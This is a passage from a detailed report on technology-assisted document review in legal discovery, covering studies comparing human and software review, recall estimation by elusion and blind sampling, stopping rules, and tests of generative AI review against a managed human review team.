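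Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, worked backwards from the other figures and estimated the true precision at about 89%. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) admitted the error in a reply, again called *Humans Against the Machines*, and published the missing numbers:

| | Experts: responsive | Experts: non-responsive | Total |
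|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted | 1,190 | 194 | 1,384 |
| Reviewers rejected | 57 | 161 | 218 |
| Total | 1,247 | 355 | 1,602 |

The software alone had a precision of 77.8% (1,247 of 1,602). Human review raised precision to 86.0% (1,190 of 1,384) but lowered recall from the assumed 75% to 71.6%. The gain in precision was about half what the 2020 article had reported, and the loss of recall was larger than it had reported. F1 rose from about 76% to 78%.

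The reviewers' task was to catch non-responsive documents, but they caught only 161 of the 355 (45%). They also removed about one responsive document for every three non-responsive ones.

Keeling and colleagues maintain that their conclusions stand because, in a production of nearly four million documents, an eight-point gain in precision keeps hundreds of thousands of non-responsive documents, some of them sensitive, from the other side. This benefits the producing party, but the requesting party misses responsive documents, and the 2020 article itself called recall the more important measure for lawyers, regulators and courts.

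Grossman and Cormack's more basic objection is that both sides of the experiment used software to choose the documents and differed only in whether people checked its choices. Even a large gain from checking would not have supported the claim in the article's subtitle that manual review of a whole collection is superior. The experiment also covered only one case and had no margins of error.

Their comment did not dispute the 2020 article's further conclusion that software can't reliably pick out the documents lawyers go on to use at depositions and trials. These are much rarer than responsive documents. The article cites a 2008 survey of major cases that went to trial, in which the parties produced almost five million pages on average and marked 4,772 as exhibits, about one page in a thousand. The 2016 Total Recall track had found no such weakness, but its judgments of which documents were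 important came from assessors who weren't preparing for a trial.

### When people reject what the software finds

Cormack and Grossman had already measured the effect of human checking in 2017. They simulated continuous active learning on the 49 search topics for which Voorhees had collected three sets of judgments. They used the judgments of one of the two later assessors as the reviewer's decisions and those of the topic author as the gold standard.

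| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review of everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| Everything the software showed the reviewer | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| Only what the reviewer then accepted | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| The same, with a second opinion on some documents | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

The software showed the reviewer 94% of the documents that the topic author considered relevant, and the reviewer rejected about four in ten of them. The reviewer had therefore seen and rejected most of the relevant documents that were missed, so better ranking would have done little to improve recall.

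In the last row, a second assessor settled disagreements between the reviewer and the software. The software treated documents before the bend in the gain curve as relevant and those after it as non-relevant. Settling these disagreements took only about 750 extra judgments per topic and raised recall by nine percentage points.

The software also worked well with a weak reviewer. On one topic, the two assessors had recall of 34% and 59%, yet the software found relevant documents at almost the same pace whichever of them trained it.

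The figures in the manual review row are the least reliable. Each assessor judged only about 300 of the collection's 567,528 documents per topic, so their scores for the whole collection were extrapolated, as were those of the reviewers in 2009.

### One archivist's 401,960 emails

The second half of the 2017 article used an existing manual review. Roger Christman, the senior state records archivist of Virginia, had read 401,960 emails from former governor Tim Kaine's administration before the state published the open ones in 2014. He first picked out emails about the Virginia Tech shooting, which were under a legal hold. He then separated archival records from the rest, and finally decided which archival records to restrict.

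At least two years later, Christman judged a sample of 2,798 of the emails again without seeing his earlier decisions. Two months later, he reviewed the 901 emails on which his first two judgments differed, again without seeing those judgments, and his third judgment was final. The gold standard was therefore his own considered opinion, which removes differences in how lawyers interpret a request.

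Christman's first two readings overlapped by 81% for the legal hold, 60% for archival records and 64% for restricted ones. Most pairs of different assessors overlap less, but an expert doing his own job still disagreed with himself on many documents. He called the final round "a challenging review", which suggests that many of the 901 documents were hard to classify, and not just misjudged through inattention.

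Cormack and Grossman then simulated what would have happened if he had used continuous active learning. His original labels trained the software, and his second reading supplied the second opinion where he and the software disagreed:

| Decision | Manual: recall / precision | Emails read | Simulated TAR: recall / precision | Emails read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold | 97% / 91% | 401,960 | 96% / 96% | 40,522 |
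| Archival record | 89% / 84% | 381,819 | 90% / 89% | 332,410 |
| Restricted record | 98% / 75% | 146,594 | 95% / 80% | 38,048 |

Manual review and TAR had about the same recall, but TAR's precision was about five percentage points higher. This manual review was far better than those of 2009, with recall of 89% or more on all three decisions. One motivated expert had read every document himself, and the main improvement TAR could offer was to reduce the amount of reading.

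How much reading TAR would have saved depended on richness, the share of emails that were relevant. Christman could have skipped 90% of the emails for the legal hold and 74% for restricted records, but only 13% for archival records. At least 30% of the emails in that round were archival, and he would still have had to read every one that the software found.

The gain in precision is harder to credit to the software, because simulated TAR had the benefit of Christman's second reading, while the manual review was scored on his first reading alone. The software did select which emails he reread, and that selection may well be useful. To measure its value, Cormack and Grossman would have had to give the manual review the same number of second readings, with the emails chosen in some simpler way.

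## Estimating what a review has missed

A lawyer who has to certify a response next week doesn't have the gold standard that researchers could build, sometimes years after a review, to compare people with software. Cormack and Grossman noted in 2015 that a tool's good average performance is little comfort to that lawyer if the tool fails in the case at hand. The review team therefore has to estimate its own recall by reading a random sample of documents.

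Suppose a review of 100,000 documents marks 5,000 as responsive, of which 4,000 are. The other 95,000 go into the discard pile. If 1% of the pile is responsive, the review has missed 950 documents and its recall is 4,000 / 4,950, or 81%. If 3% is responsive, it has missed 2,850 and its recall is 58%. Someone who read only a few dozen of the discarded documents could hardly tell which rate was correct.

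### Three ways to sample

Any estimate requires reading discarded documents, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. A second collection could have the same 5,000 marked documents, but with every discarded document responsive. A team that reads only the marked documents would see the same thing in both cases, so it could not rule out the second.

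The simplest method is to sample the whole collection at random and read the sample without regard to what the review decided:

recall ≈ responsive documents in the sample that the review found / all responsive documents in the sample

A sample of 1,500 would contain about 74 responsive documents. The review would have found about 60 of them, which gives 81%.

An elusion test samples only the discard pile:

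missed documents ≈ size of the pile × (responsive documents in the sample / sample size)

recall ≈ found / (found + missed)

If 15 of 1,500 discarded documents are responsive, elusion is 1%, the estimate of missed documents is 950, and recall is again 81%. The recall figure assumes someone has verified that 4,000 of the 5,000 marked documents are responsive. A team that assumed all its reviewers' labels were correct would use 5,000 instead and calculate 84%.

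A stratified sample, like the one TREC drew in 2009, takes documents from different groups at different rates. This lets the team read more documents from the groups it is most uncertain about. To estimate the total number of responsive documents, the team multiplies the share of responsive documents in each group's sample by the size of the group, then adds up the results.

### How wide the interval is

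Finding 15 responsive documents in a sample of 1,500 gives an estimated elusion of 1%, but the true rate could be lower or higher. The usual exact method, Clopper-Pearson, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.56% to 1.64%. It excludes rates so low that 15 or more responsive documents would turn up less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that 15 or fewer would turn up less than 2.5% of the time. The interval corresponds to about 530 to 1,560 missed documents, which puts recall between 72% and 88%.

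Review teams often describe a sample by its margin of error, which can mislead. A sample of 385 documents is enough for "95% confidence with a 5% margin of error", but that margin applies to elusion, not recall. If four of the 385 documents were responsive, recall could be anywhere from about 61% to 94%.

The calculation becomes harder when the number of responsive documents found is also an estimate. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, tested several methods of calculating confidence intervals for recall on simulated collections, including a set designed to resemble legal discovery. On the legal set, the 95% interval based on the normal curve, which the TREC legal track had used, contained the true recall only 86% of the time. The same method gave an impossible upper limit of 107% recall for the University of Waterloo's entry on the 2009 prepay request.

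Webber recommends simulating many pairs of totals, for documents found and documents missed, that are plausible given what the samples contained. Computing recall for each pair and keeping the middle 95% of the values gives an interval that contained the true recall 95% of the time. For Waterloo, the interval runs from 45% to 93%.

Recall estimates tend to be too high when samples are small. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 responsive documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it leaves unretrieved, so its recall is 25%. If many teams each sampled 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, their estimates would average 31%. About one team in twenty would find no responsive documents in its unretrieved sample and report perfect recall. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own work a reason to prefer small samples, if they report a single figure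 without an interval.

### Why rare documents need large samples

The width of the interval depends mainly on how many responsive documents the sample contains, not on how many documents it contains in total. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, a random sample of the whole collection needs about 246 responsive documents. To get within ten points it needs 62. The amount of reading follows from richness:

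| Richness | Documents to read for ±10 points | Documents to read for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 620 | 2,460 |
| 5% | 1,240 | 4,920 |
| 1% | 6,200 | 24,600 |
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 246,000 |

The opioid sample that Cormack and Grossman used in 2026 held only 73 responsive documents, so the intervals around the recall estimates are wide. One review had found 47 of the 73, an estimated recall of 64% (interval 52% to 75%). Another had found 64, or 88% (interval 78% to 94%).

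Elusion tests have the same problem. Suppose the review in the example still marks 5,000 documents, but only 400 of them are responsive and it misses 95 other responsive documents. Recall is still 81%, but elusion is now 0.1%. The team would have to read about 15,000 discarded documents to expect 15 responsive ones. A sample of 1,500 has a 22% chance of containing none, in which case the team would estimate recall at 100%. It could conclude only that elusion is probably below 0.2%, or 190 missed documents, which is compatible with a recall of 68%.

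To be 95% confident that a pile of 95,000 documents contains fewer than 100 responsive ones, a team has to read about 2,800 of them and find no responsive ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid method can do much better, even if it chooses each document based on the earlier ones and is given the labels of all the marked documents. The number to read always grows roughly as the size of the pile divided by the number of missed documents the team wants to rule out.

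### When the checker makes mistakes

All these formulas assume that whoever reads the sample labels it correctly. If s is the share of responsive documents the checker recognises, f the share of non-responsive ones the checker wrongly accepts, and e the true elusion, then on average

measured elusion = s × e + f × (1 − e)

In the example, where true recall is 81%, this gives:

| Checker | Marked responsive in the sample of 1,500 | Estimated elusion | Estimated recall |
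|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 15 | 1.0% | 81% |
| Misses 30% of responsive documents | 10 or 11 | 0.7% | 86% |
| Wrongly accepts 1% of non-responsive documents | 30 | 2.0% | 68% |
| Does both | 25 | 1.7% | 71% |

A careless checker who overlooks responsive documents raises the review's apparent recall by five points, even though the review has found no more documents. False positives lower apparent recall, and by more, because the sample contains 99 non-responsive documents for every responsive one. The volunteers on the 2009 prepay request wrongly marked about 3.9% of non-responsive messages as responsive. A checker with that error rate who missed no responsive documents would make 81% recall look like 46%.

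The two kinds of error can also cancel out. A checker who missed 30% of responsive documents and wrongly accepted 0.3% of the others would get almost exactly the right figure, so a plausible figure is not evidence that the checker is accurate.

Webber suggests having a more authoritative reviewer recheck some of the labels to estimate the error rates, and then correcting for them, though these estimates also have sampling errors. Rechecking the 25 or so documents marked responsive takes an hour and removes the false positives, but finding the responsive documents that were missed means rereading nearly 1,500 others. A team that rechecks only the documents marked responsive removes the errors that lower its estimated recall but keeps those that raise it.

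Checkers may also have a reason to find few responsive documents. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues observed that, in a billion-dollar Irish lawsuit over a failed insurer's accounts, the people who read an elusion sample had often done the review themselves. They knew the sample was not supposed to contain responsive documents and that finding some would prolong the work. Harbison and colleagues think the checkers applied a stricter standard than in the review, consciously or not. On one loosely worded request, checkers could justify rejecting practically everything in the sample, and estimated recall was 98% on the first test and 100% on the second.

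### Blind samples from end to end

An elusion test can also leave out documents that reviewers opened and wrongly rejected. Suppose the reviewers in the example accepted 5,000 documents, rejected 10,000 and never opened the other 85,000. Of the 950 missed documents, 600 are among the rejected ones. If the team samples only the unopened documents, it will find an elusion of 0.4% and report 92% recall.

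This division is plausible, since reviewers in the 2017 simulations described earlier rejected about four in ten of the relevant documents that the software showed them. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from the discovery specialists' association ACEDS, recommends sampling all three groups for this reason.

An end-to-end test does so and mixes the sampled documents together. The checker sees them in random order, without knowing which group they came from or what anyone decided before:

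| Group | Documents | Sampled | Judged responsive | Estimated responsive in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by reviewers | 5,000 | 500 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Read and rejected | 10,000 | 500 | 30 | 600 |
| Never opened | 85,000 | 1,500 | 6 | 340 |

Estimated recall is 4,000 / 4,940, or 81%. The test no longer counts every acceptance by the reviewers as correct, and their wrong rejections lower the estimate.

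Blinding also makes the recall estimate less sensitive to the checker's errors. If the checker misses 30% of responsive documents in every group, all three estimates shrink by 30% and recall stays at 81%. In an elusion test, the same error rate lowers only the estimate of missed documents, so recall looks higher than it is. Even with blinding, the errors probably cancel only partly, because the documents a review has missed tend to be borderline, and the checker is likely to overlook those more often than obvious ones.

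False positives don't cancel at all. Each document sampled from the unreviewed set represents 57 others, so wrongly marking two or three as relevant adds over a hundred documents to the estimate of what the review missed. It is worth having a second reviewer check the few sampled documents marked relevant, as long as that reviewer also doesn't know which set they came from.

The sample should also include documents removed in any earlier step. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and commentators for wanting only the TAR tool validated, while keyword culling and manual review stay exempt "as they have always been". The arithmetic doesn't depend on how a document was discarded, so the same test works for a purely manual review.

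### What a blind test found in Ireland

The Irish lawsuit provides a rare comparison of elusion tests with blind ones. The insurer's administrators had over 300 million documents to search and wanted to use Grossman and Cormack's CAL tool. They set up a test on 169,000 of the documents to convince the court that the tool was at least as good as the leading commercial one.

In a study that Grossman, Cormack and the Irish team reported in 2024, barristers worked through ten broad requests, once with each of two tools. The researchers then drew a sample for each request. They sorted documents into ten groups, according to which tool had retrieved them and how the barristers had coded them, and took 400 from each group. They added 1,600 documents that neither tool had retrieved, for a total of 5,600. An independent reviewer judged the documents without seeing any earlier coding.

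For the commercial tool they also ran the elusion test that its maker recommended, first with the original reviewers and then with different ones. The case settled before they could finish, so blind results exist for only six requests:

| Request | CAL tool, blind test | Commercial tool, blind test | Commercial tool, elusion test by original reviewers | Commercial tool, elusion test by other reviewers |
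|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 87% | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 56% | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 78% | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 59% | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 93% | 55% | 91% | 40% |

The original reviewers' elusion tests gave higher recall estimates than the blind test on five of the six requests, by 16 to 36 percentage points. The elusion tests put the commercial tool's recall at 89% or higher on three requests, while the blind test put it below 70% on every request.

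Having other people read the elusion samples changed individual results a great deal but hardly changed the average, which was 70% for the original reviewers and 69% for the others. The blind average was 52%, so using independent readers evidently wasn't enough to fix the test. Most of the gap probably comes from counting as correct every document the reviewers had accepted and leaving out the ones they had wrongly rejected.

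These figures warrant some caution. Grossman and Cormack were testing their own tool against a competitor's, and their published formula doesn't show how they scaled the counts to the size of each group. Harbison and colleagues list slightly different results for the same tests, with the commercial tool's blind recall at 73% on request 1 and 88% on request 3. The 88% figure would eliminate the gap on request 3, but the other gaps remain large under either set of numbers.

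An independent checker isn't necessarily a better judge than the original reviewer. In five of the Irish reviews, solicitors who knew the case well reread a tenth of the documents. On one request, the two barristers agreed with each other on 74% of decisions, while one agreed with the solicitors on 72% and the other on 69%. A blind test measures agreement with one more fallible reader, so recall of 65% may partly mean that this reader interpreted the request more broadly.

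Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, accept this limit and aim instead to compare the recall of a TAR process with what exhaustive manual review would have achieved. They present two ways to do this by building blind judgments into the process, again using the Irish case as an illustration.

Suppose an independent checker identifies 100 responsive documents in a random sample. Without telling the reviewers, the team adds these documents to their ordinary queue, and the reviewers mark 80 as responsive. Manual review of the whole collection would therefore have achieved about 80% recall by the checker's standard. If the TAR review found 76 of the 100, its recall is only four points below that of full manual review, the most expensive alternative, even though 76% looks mediocre on its own. A stricter or looser checker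 would change both numbers, but the gap between them should change much less.

### Deciding when to stop

In continuous active learning, the team also needs to know during the review whether it has found enough relevant documents. The easiest rule to apply is a fixed budget, such as stopping after 15,000 documents. This makes the cost predictable but does not measure recall. Even so, a small case may not justify doing more.

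Another common rule is to stop when reviewers are finding few responsive documents. The Irish reviewers were to stop once fewer than 5% of documents were responsive in three successive batches of 200. Under this rule, when the review ends depends on who is reading. On one request with four reviewers, Harbison and colleagues saw the share of documents that one reviewer marked responsive fall from 92% to 3% within nine batches. Another reviewer, working at about the same speed, was still accepting 86% twelve batches later, having come to interpret the request much more broadly.

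Some teams sample the collection at the start, estimate how many responsive documents it holds, and stop once they have found, say, 80% of that number. In the example, a sample of 1,500 could easily contain anything from 60 to 90 responsive documents. With 60, the team would estimate a total of 4,000 and stop at 3,200, for an actual recall of 65%. With 90, it would estimate 6,000 and have to find 4,800, which is 97% recall. If the estimate is high enough, the team never reaches its target and reads the whole collection.

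In *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016), Cormack and Grossman propose a stopping rule with a guarantee. Before the review, someone reads random documents until they find ten responsive ones, called the target set. The review then proceeds independently of this set and stops once it has found all ten.

The rule guarantees recall of at least 70% with 95% probability. It stops too early only if all ten targets are among the first 70% of responsive documents that the review finds, and the chance of that is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. Finding the ten targets requires reading about 200 documents at the richness in the example, 1,000 at 1% richness, and 10,000 at 0.1%.

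Their knee method needs no random sample. It looks for the bend in the gain curve, the knee, and compares how fast responsive documents turned up before and after it:

ratio = (found before the knee / read before the knee) / ((found after the knee + 1) / read after the knee)

Suppose the reviewers in the example accepted 4,200 of the first 6,000 documents they read and 800 of the next 9,000. The acceptance rates are 0.70 and 0.089, a ratio of 7.9. The reviewers stop when the ratio reaches 6, provided they have read at least 1,000 documents and found at least 150 responsive ones. If they have found fewer than 150, the bend is harder to trust, so the required ratio is higher, up to 156 when they have found none.

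Nobody has proved that the knee method works. It assumes that the software ranks well, and Cormack and Grossman chose the thresholds by experience. They tested both methods by simulation on 555 topics, including these:

| Collection | Topics | Target set: topics reaching 70% recall | Target set: average documents read | Knee: topics reaching 70% recall | Knee: average documents read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
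| Public emails, hacker forums and local news | 30 | 100% | 44,079 | 93% | 5,244 |
| Reuters news categories | 103 | 96% | 83,412 | 99% | 60,645 |
| News topics with 161 or fewer relevant documents | 249 | 89% | 169,907 | 100% | 7,575 |
| Governor Kaine's emails | 4 | 100% | 119,644 | 100% | 172,774 |

The knee method required far less reading where relevant documents were rare, and it was about as reliable as the target-set method, which fell short of its guaranteed 95% on the third collection. However, the knee method offers no mathematical guarantee that a party could cite. The simulated reviewers in these tests also answered from stored labels, so their standard never drifted during a review.

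A later model-based rule, from *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimates the number of responsive documents as the review proceeds and does not stop the review until the estimate is stable. It stopped closer to the desired recall than the other rules it was tested against, but it does not guarantee that recall either.

### The quantile method

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, generalise the target set to any recall goal and any sample size. The team reads a random sample, notes how many responsive documents it contains, and works out in advance how many of those the review must come across before it may stop. If the sample has r responsive documents and the goal is 80% recall, the required number j is the smallest for which

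probability that a review with 80% recall has found fewer than j of the r ≥ 95%

For the 100,000 documents in the example, the rule works out like this:

| Responsive documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Share | Random documents to read first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 280 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 610 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 1,010 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 3,190 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 9,230 |

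Every row gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, regardless of which software the team uses or the order in which it reads the documents. A larger sample lets the review stop sooner because the team needs a smaller safety margin, but the confidence level and minimum recall stay the same.

That can save a lot, since the last responsive documents are the most expensive to find. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 161,000 news stories, repeating each with 100 different samples. For one category, the worst result with a sample of 14 responsive documents cost 14 times as much as the worst with a sample of 30. For another, the worst run with a sample of 14 required reading 152,324 documents, nearly the whole collection. They add that a litigant who must produce 80% of its responsive documents does not want to give its opponent 90%.

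The guarantee depends on the sample being labelled correctly, and false positives are again the main danger. Suppose the checker reads 1,010 documents, recognises all 50 responsive ones and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. The sample appears to contain about 60 responsive documents, and the rule requires the review to find 54 of them. Only 50 are actually responsive, so even with a perfect ranking, the review would have to find four of the ten mislabelled ones, which could be anywhere among the irrelevant documents. The target set is even more vulnerable to such errors, because a single mislabelled document can keep the review going almost indefinitely.

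### Testing until a sample passes

The quantile method fixes its stopping point before the review starts. Many teams instead estimate recall after every batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches the goal. Lewis and colleagues show that this makes true recall fall short of the goal on average. Estimates from a sample vary around the true recall, so a team that stops as soon as one reaches the goal will tend to stop when the estimate is too high.

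The proof uses a simple case in which every document is responsive and the goal is 50% recall. With a sample of n documents, the team stops once the review has reached half of the sample. In a large collection, its true recall then averages 0.5 × n / (n + 1), or about 45% for a sample of ten.

The problem is worse when a team draws a new elusion sample each time the review seems finished and continues reviewing if the sample contains any responsive documents. At 1% elusion, a sample of 300 has only a 5% chance of containing none. If the team runs the test ten times while the review finds almost nothing new, the chance that at least one sample contains none is about 40%. A report that mentions only the last test would make the review look nearly perfect.

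Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow a team to improve its review after a failed test, but not to certify the improved version with the same labels, because the team has learned from them where to look. It needs a fresh sample or a plan for repeated testing made in advance. Fresh samples alone would not have helped in the example above, where every sample was new. The team could have decided beforehand to run at most five tests, each strict enough that a pile with 1% elusion would pass only 1% of the time. This takes about 460 documents per test instead of 300 and keeps the total risk of passing such a pile below 5%.

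### Doing without a recall target

Under a fixed recall goal, such as 70%, a review fails at 69% and succeeds at 71%. In 2016, Cormack and Grossman proposed scoring a review by a loss of (1 − recall)², which penalizes large shortfalls from full recall much more heavily than small ones. The loss is 0.096 at 69% recall, 0.084 at 71% and 0.0025 at 95%.

Two papers propose stopping rules that don't use a recall target. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) assigns a cost to reading a document and a value to finding a relevant one, and proposes stopping when further reading no longer seems worth its cost. In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, these rules generally balanced benefit and cost better than rules that aim at a recall target. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) stop the review once the documents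 read so far contain enough information to answer the medical question. This saved a great deal of reading, and in most cases the conclusion matched the one drawn from all the evidence.

Neither idea is easy to apply in a lawsuit. A medical researcher pays for the reading and also wants the answer, so one person can weigh the cost against the benefit. In discovery, the producing party pays for the search but its opponent benefits from the documents found, and the two are unlikely to agree on what one more document is worth.

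## Generative AI review compared with managed review

Continuous active learning (CAL) depends on people labelling documents throughout the review. In generative AI review, lawyers write a description of what they are looking for, and a large language model applies it to every document. A federal court in California treated this method as a new form of technology-assisted review in June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026).

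The best-known test, published the same month, measured recall of 88% for the AI and 64% for a 24-person review team. In October, a reanalysis of the same data attributed most of the gap to who made the final decision on each document.

### From coding guide to prompt

Lawyers usually base the prompt for a generative AI review on the coding guide they would give to human reviewers. *Beyond the Bar*, by Omrani, Yang and colleagues, describes how they did this for a 2024 prototype at Relativity, which sells document review software. They kept the definition of responsiveness, the important names and terms, and the descriptions of issues in the case. They left out the sections on privilege and personal data because instructions that don't apply, which people can easily ignore, may make a model label documents less accurately.

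The software sends the model the same prompt with one document at a time. The model quotes passages that suggest the document is responsive, gives reasons for and against, and assigns a score. Relativity's commercial tool, aiR for Review, uses this scale:

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Highly relevant | Direct, strong evidence |
| 3 | Relevant | Supporting passages in the text |
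| 2 | Borderline | Some content that might relate to the case |
| 1 | Not relevant | No evidence found |
| 0 | Junk | No useful information, such as an empty file |
| −1 | Error | The tool could not analyse the document |

Before running the prompt on the whole collection, the lawyers try it on a small sample, compare the model's labels with human ones, and rewrite the parts of the prompt that caused errors. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the results.

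Unlike CAL, this approach needs no training labels, although people still have to label a sample to test the prompt. It also sorts documents into a few categories, whereas CAL ranks them individually. A CAL team can stop anywhere in the ranking and can see responsive documents becoming rarer as it reads. A team using aiR can choose little more than whether to count borderline documents as responsive.

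The reasons and quotations make each label easier to check. Software can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the document, but not that the model understood it. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, credits Maura Grossman with the point that a citation shows that the model looked at the right document, not that it interpreted the document correctly.

### The first trials

*Replacing Attorney Review* (Kenney and Jackson, 2023) reported an early experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 at the law firm Sidley Austin. In 2024, Omrani and colleagues tested a generative AI model in a live lawsuit, on a collection of 133,638 documents. They gave the model only the first version of the coding guide and estimated its recall at 96% and its precision at 60%. The senior lawyers whose judgments served as the gold standard could see the model's answers, as they would in a real case, so those answers may have influenced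 their judgments.

### A test on 1,600 documents

Keeling, Mangum and two colleagues at Redgrave, a law firm that specialises in discovery, tested aiR on a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. The final version of their article, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, appeared in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) issue.

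The team tuned the prompt on two samples of fifty documents. In the first, the model's coding differed from the original reviewers' on six documents, and two managers from the original review agreed with the model's coding on five of them. The model had also marked eight documents as borderline, none of which was responsive. It was treating certain industry terms as signs of responsiveness, so the team added to the prompt that these terms alone did not make a document responsive. In the second sample, the managers agreed with the model's coding on four of ten differences, and the team revised the prompt again.

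The model then labelled 1,600 emails and common attachments in about 35 minutes. The two managers each judged half of the documents to set the gold standard. They were instructed not to defer to the model or to the original labels, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding both.

| Model's label | Documents | Responsive by the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant | 0 | 0 |
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
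| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

Counting only the documents labelled relevant gives a recall of 83.9% (469/559) and a precision of 84.7% (469/554). An excerpt released before publication put recall at 89%. Adding the borderline documents raises recall to 96.2% but lowers precision to 58.4%. The team can only include or exclude the borderline documents as a group, and they made up nearly a quarter of the sample.

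The high precision owes a lot to the sample, in which 35% of the documents were responsive. The model wrongly labelled 8% of the non-responsive documents as relevant, or 37% if borderline labels count. With the same recall and the same error rates, precision would be much lower in collections with fewer responsive documents:

| Labels counted as responsive | Recall | Precision at 35% richness | At 7.3% | At 1% |
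|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 83.9% | 84.7% | 45% | 9% |
| Relevant and borderline | 96.2% | 58.4% | 17% | 3% |

A real collection might not do quite so badly, because much of the additional non-responsive material would be easy to reject.

The article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy also reports that the tool found responsive documents about as well as the original attorneys, with fewer false positives. It gives no recall or precision for those attorneys, so readers can't check the comparison.

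Some of the tool's failures had little to do with language. It processed only the text extracted from each file, and the study excluded about 6% of the documents because they had no text, too little or too much. When Keeling and colleagues used the model to sort documents by issue, it assigned 93 to an issue that concerned only the year 2023, but only 17 belonged there. The model had no access to the dates stored with the files. It also could not detect whether a box on a checklist was ticked, and it processed cover pages separately from the documents they described.

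The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. A newer model would probably interpret the text better, but it would have the same trouble with dates and tick boxes if the software didn't supply them.

### The Redgrave study

In June 2026, Keeling, Mangum and two other Redgrave lawyers released a working paper that compared aiR with a human team on 45,004 documents. The documents came from the drug maker Mallinckrodt's files in a public archive about the opioid industry. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded the federal rules on marketing drugs, including controlled substances, so an email that merely discussed opioid sales did not qualify.

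Mangum revised the aiR prompt 43 times over about 18 hours and then ran it once on the whole collection, according to *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks* (Robinson, 2026). In the managed review, 24 people from Cimplifi, a review vendor, read 34,409 documents in the order chosen by Relativity Active Learning (RAL), software that learns from reviewers' labels as they work. This took about 1,123 hours, or 31 documents an hour. The reviewers spent two more days, not counted in those hours, on the 10,595 documents below RAL's cut-off.

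The reviewers did not know they were in a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), so they had no special reason to work harder than usual.

Kevin Reiss, who co-wrote the working paper, was the subject-matter expert. He read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either side's labels and marked 73 responsive. The table's confidence intervals come from Cormack and Grossman, and its elusion rates come from Keeling's *Results Are In* on Relativity's blog. F1 is calculated from the other figures.

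| | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found in the sample | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| F1 | 43% | 49% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

The difference in recall is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 73 responsive documents. However, aiR achieved its higher recall by marking far more documents as responsive. The published precision implies that aiR marked about 224 of the 1,000 sampled documents and the reviewers about 120. Across the whole collection, that is roughly 10,000 documents for aiR and 5,400 for the reviewers.

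About 7,200 of aiR's 10,000 documents would be non-responsive by Reiss's standard. Keeling argues that a more inclusive review is often worthwhile in high-stakes matters. The requesting party would presumably agree, but a producing party might not want to hand over 7,200 non-responsive documents.

The reviewers eventually coded the whole collection, including the documents below the cut-off. The study therefore also shows that, by Reiss's standard, exhaustive manual review would have found about two thirds of the responsive documents.

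### Why the team's own check reported 100%

The managed review had passed its own quality check, an elusion test, which samples only the documents below RAL's cut-off. The sample contained no responsive documents, so the software reported 100% recall.

According to the working paper's explanation, quoted by ACEDS, the test could not detect responsive documents that reviewers had opened and wrongly rejected, but Reiss's sample came from the whole collection and included some of them.

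Cormack and Grossman's figures show that reviewers had opened and rejected nearly all the responsive documents that the managed review missed. RAL had ranked 97.2% of Reiss's responsive documents above the cut-off, about 71 of 73. The managed review missed 26 in all, so reviewers must have rejected about 24 of them. The gap of 36 percentage points equals the largest one in the original reviewers' elusion tests in the Irish lawsuit.

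Cameron points out that RAL also trained on the reviewers' mistakes, so a wrong rejection could lead it to rank similar documents lower. That may have happened, but it can't have lowered recall much here, because the cut-off was low enough to include 76% of the collection.

The 24 rejections were not necessarily all mistakes. The 64% figure depends on Reiss's reading of a difficult standard, and the reviewers also marked as responsive 73 sampled documents that he rejected. The gap between the internal check and the blind sample might have been smaller with another expert.

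### The expert's second look

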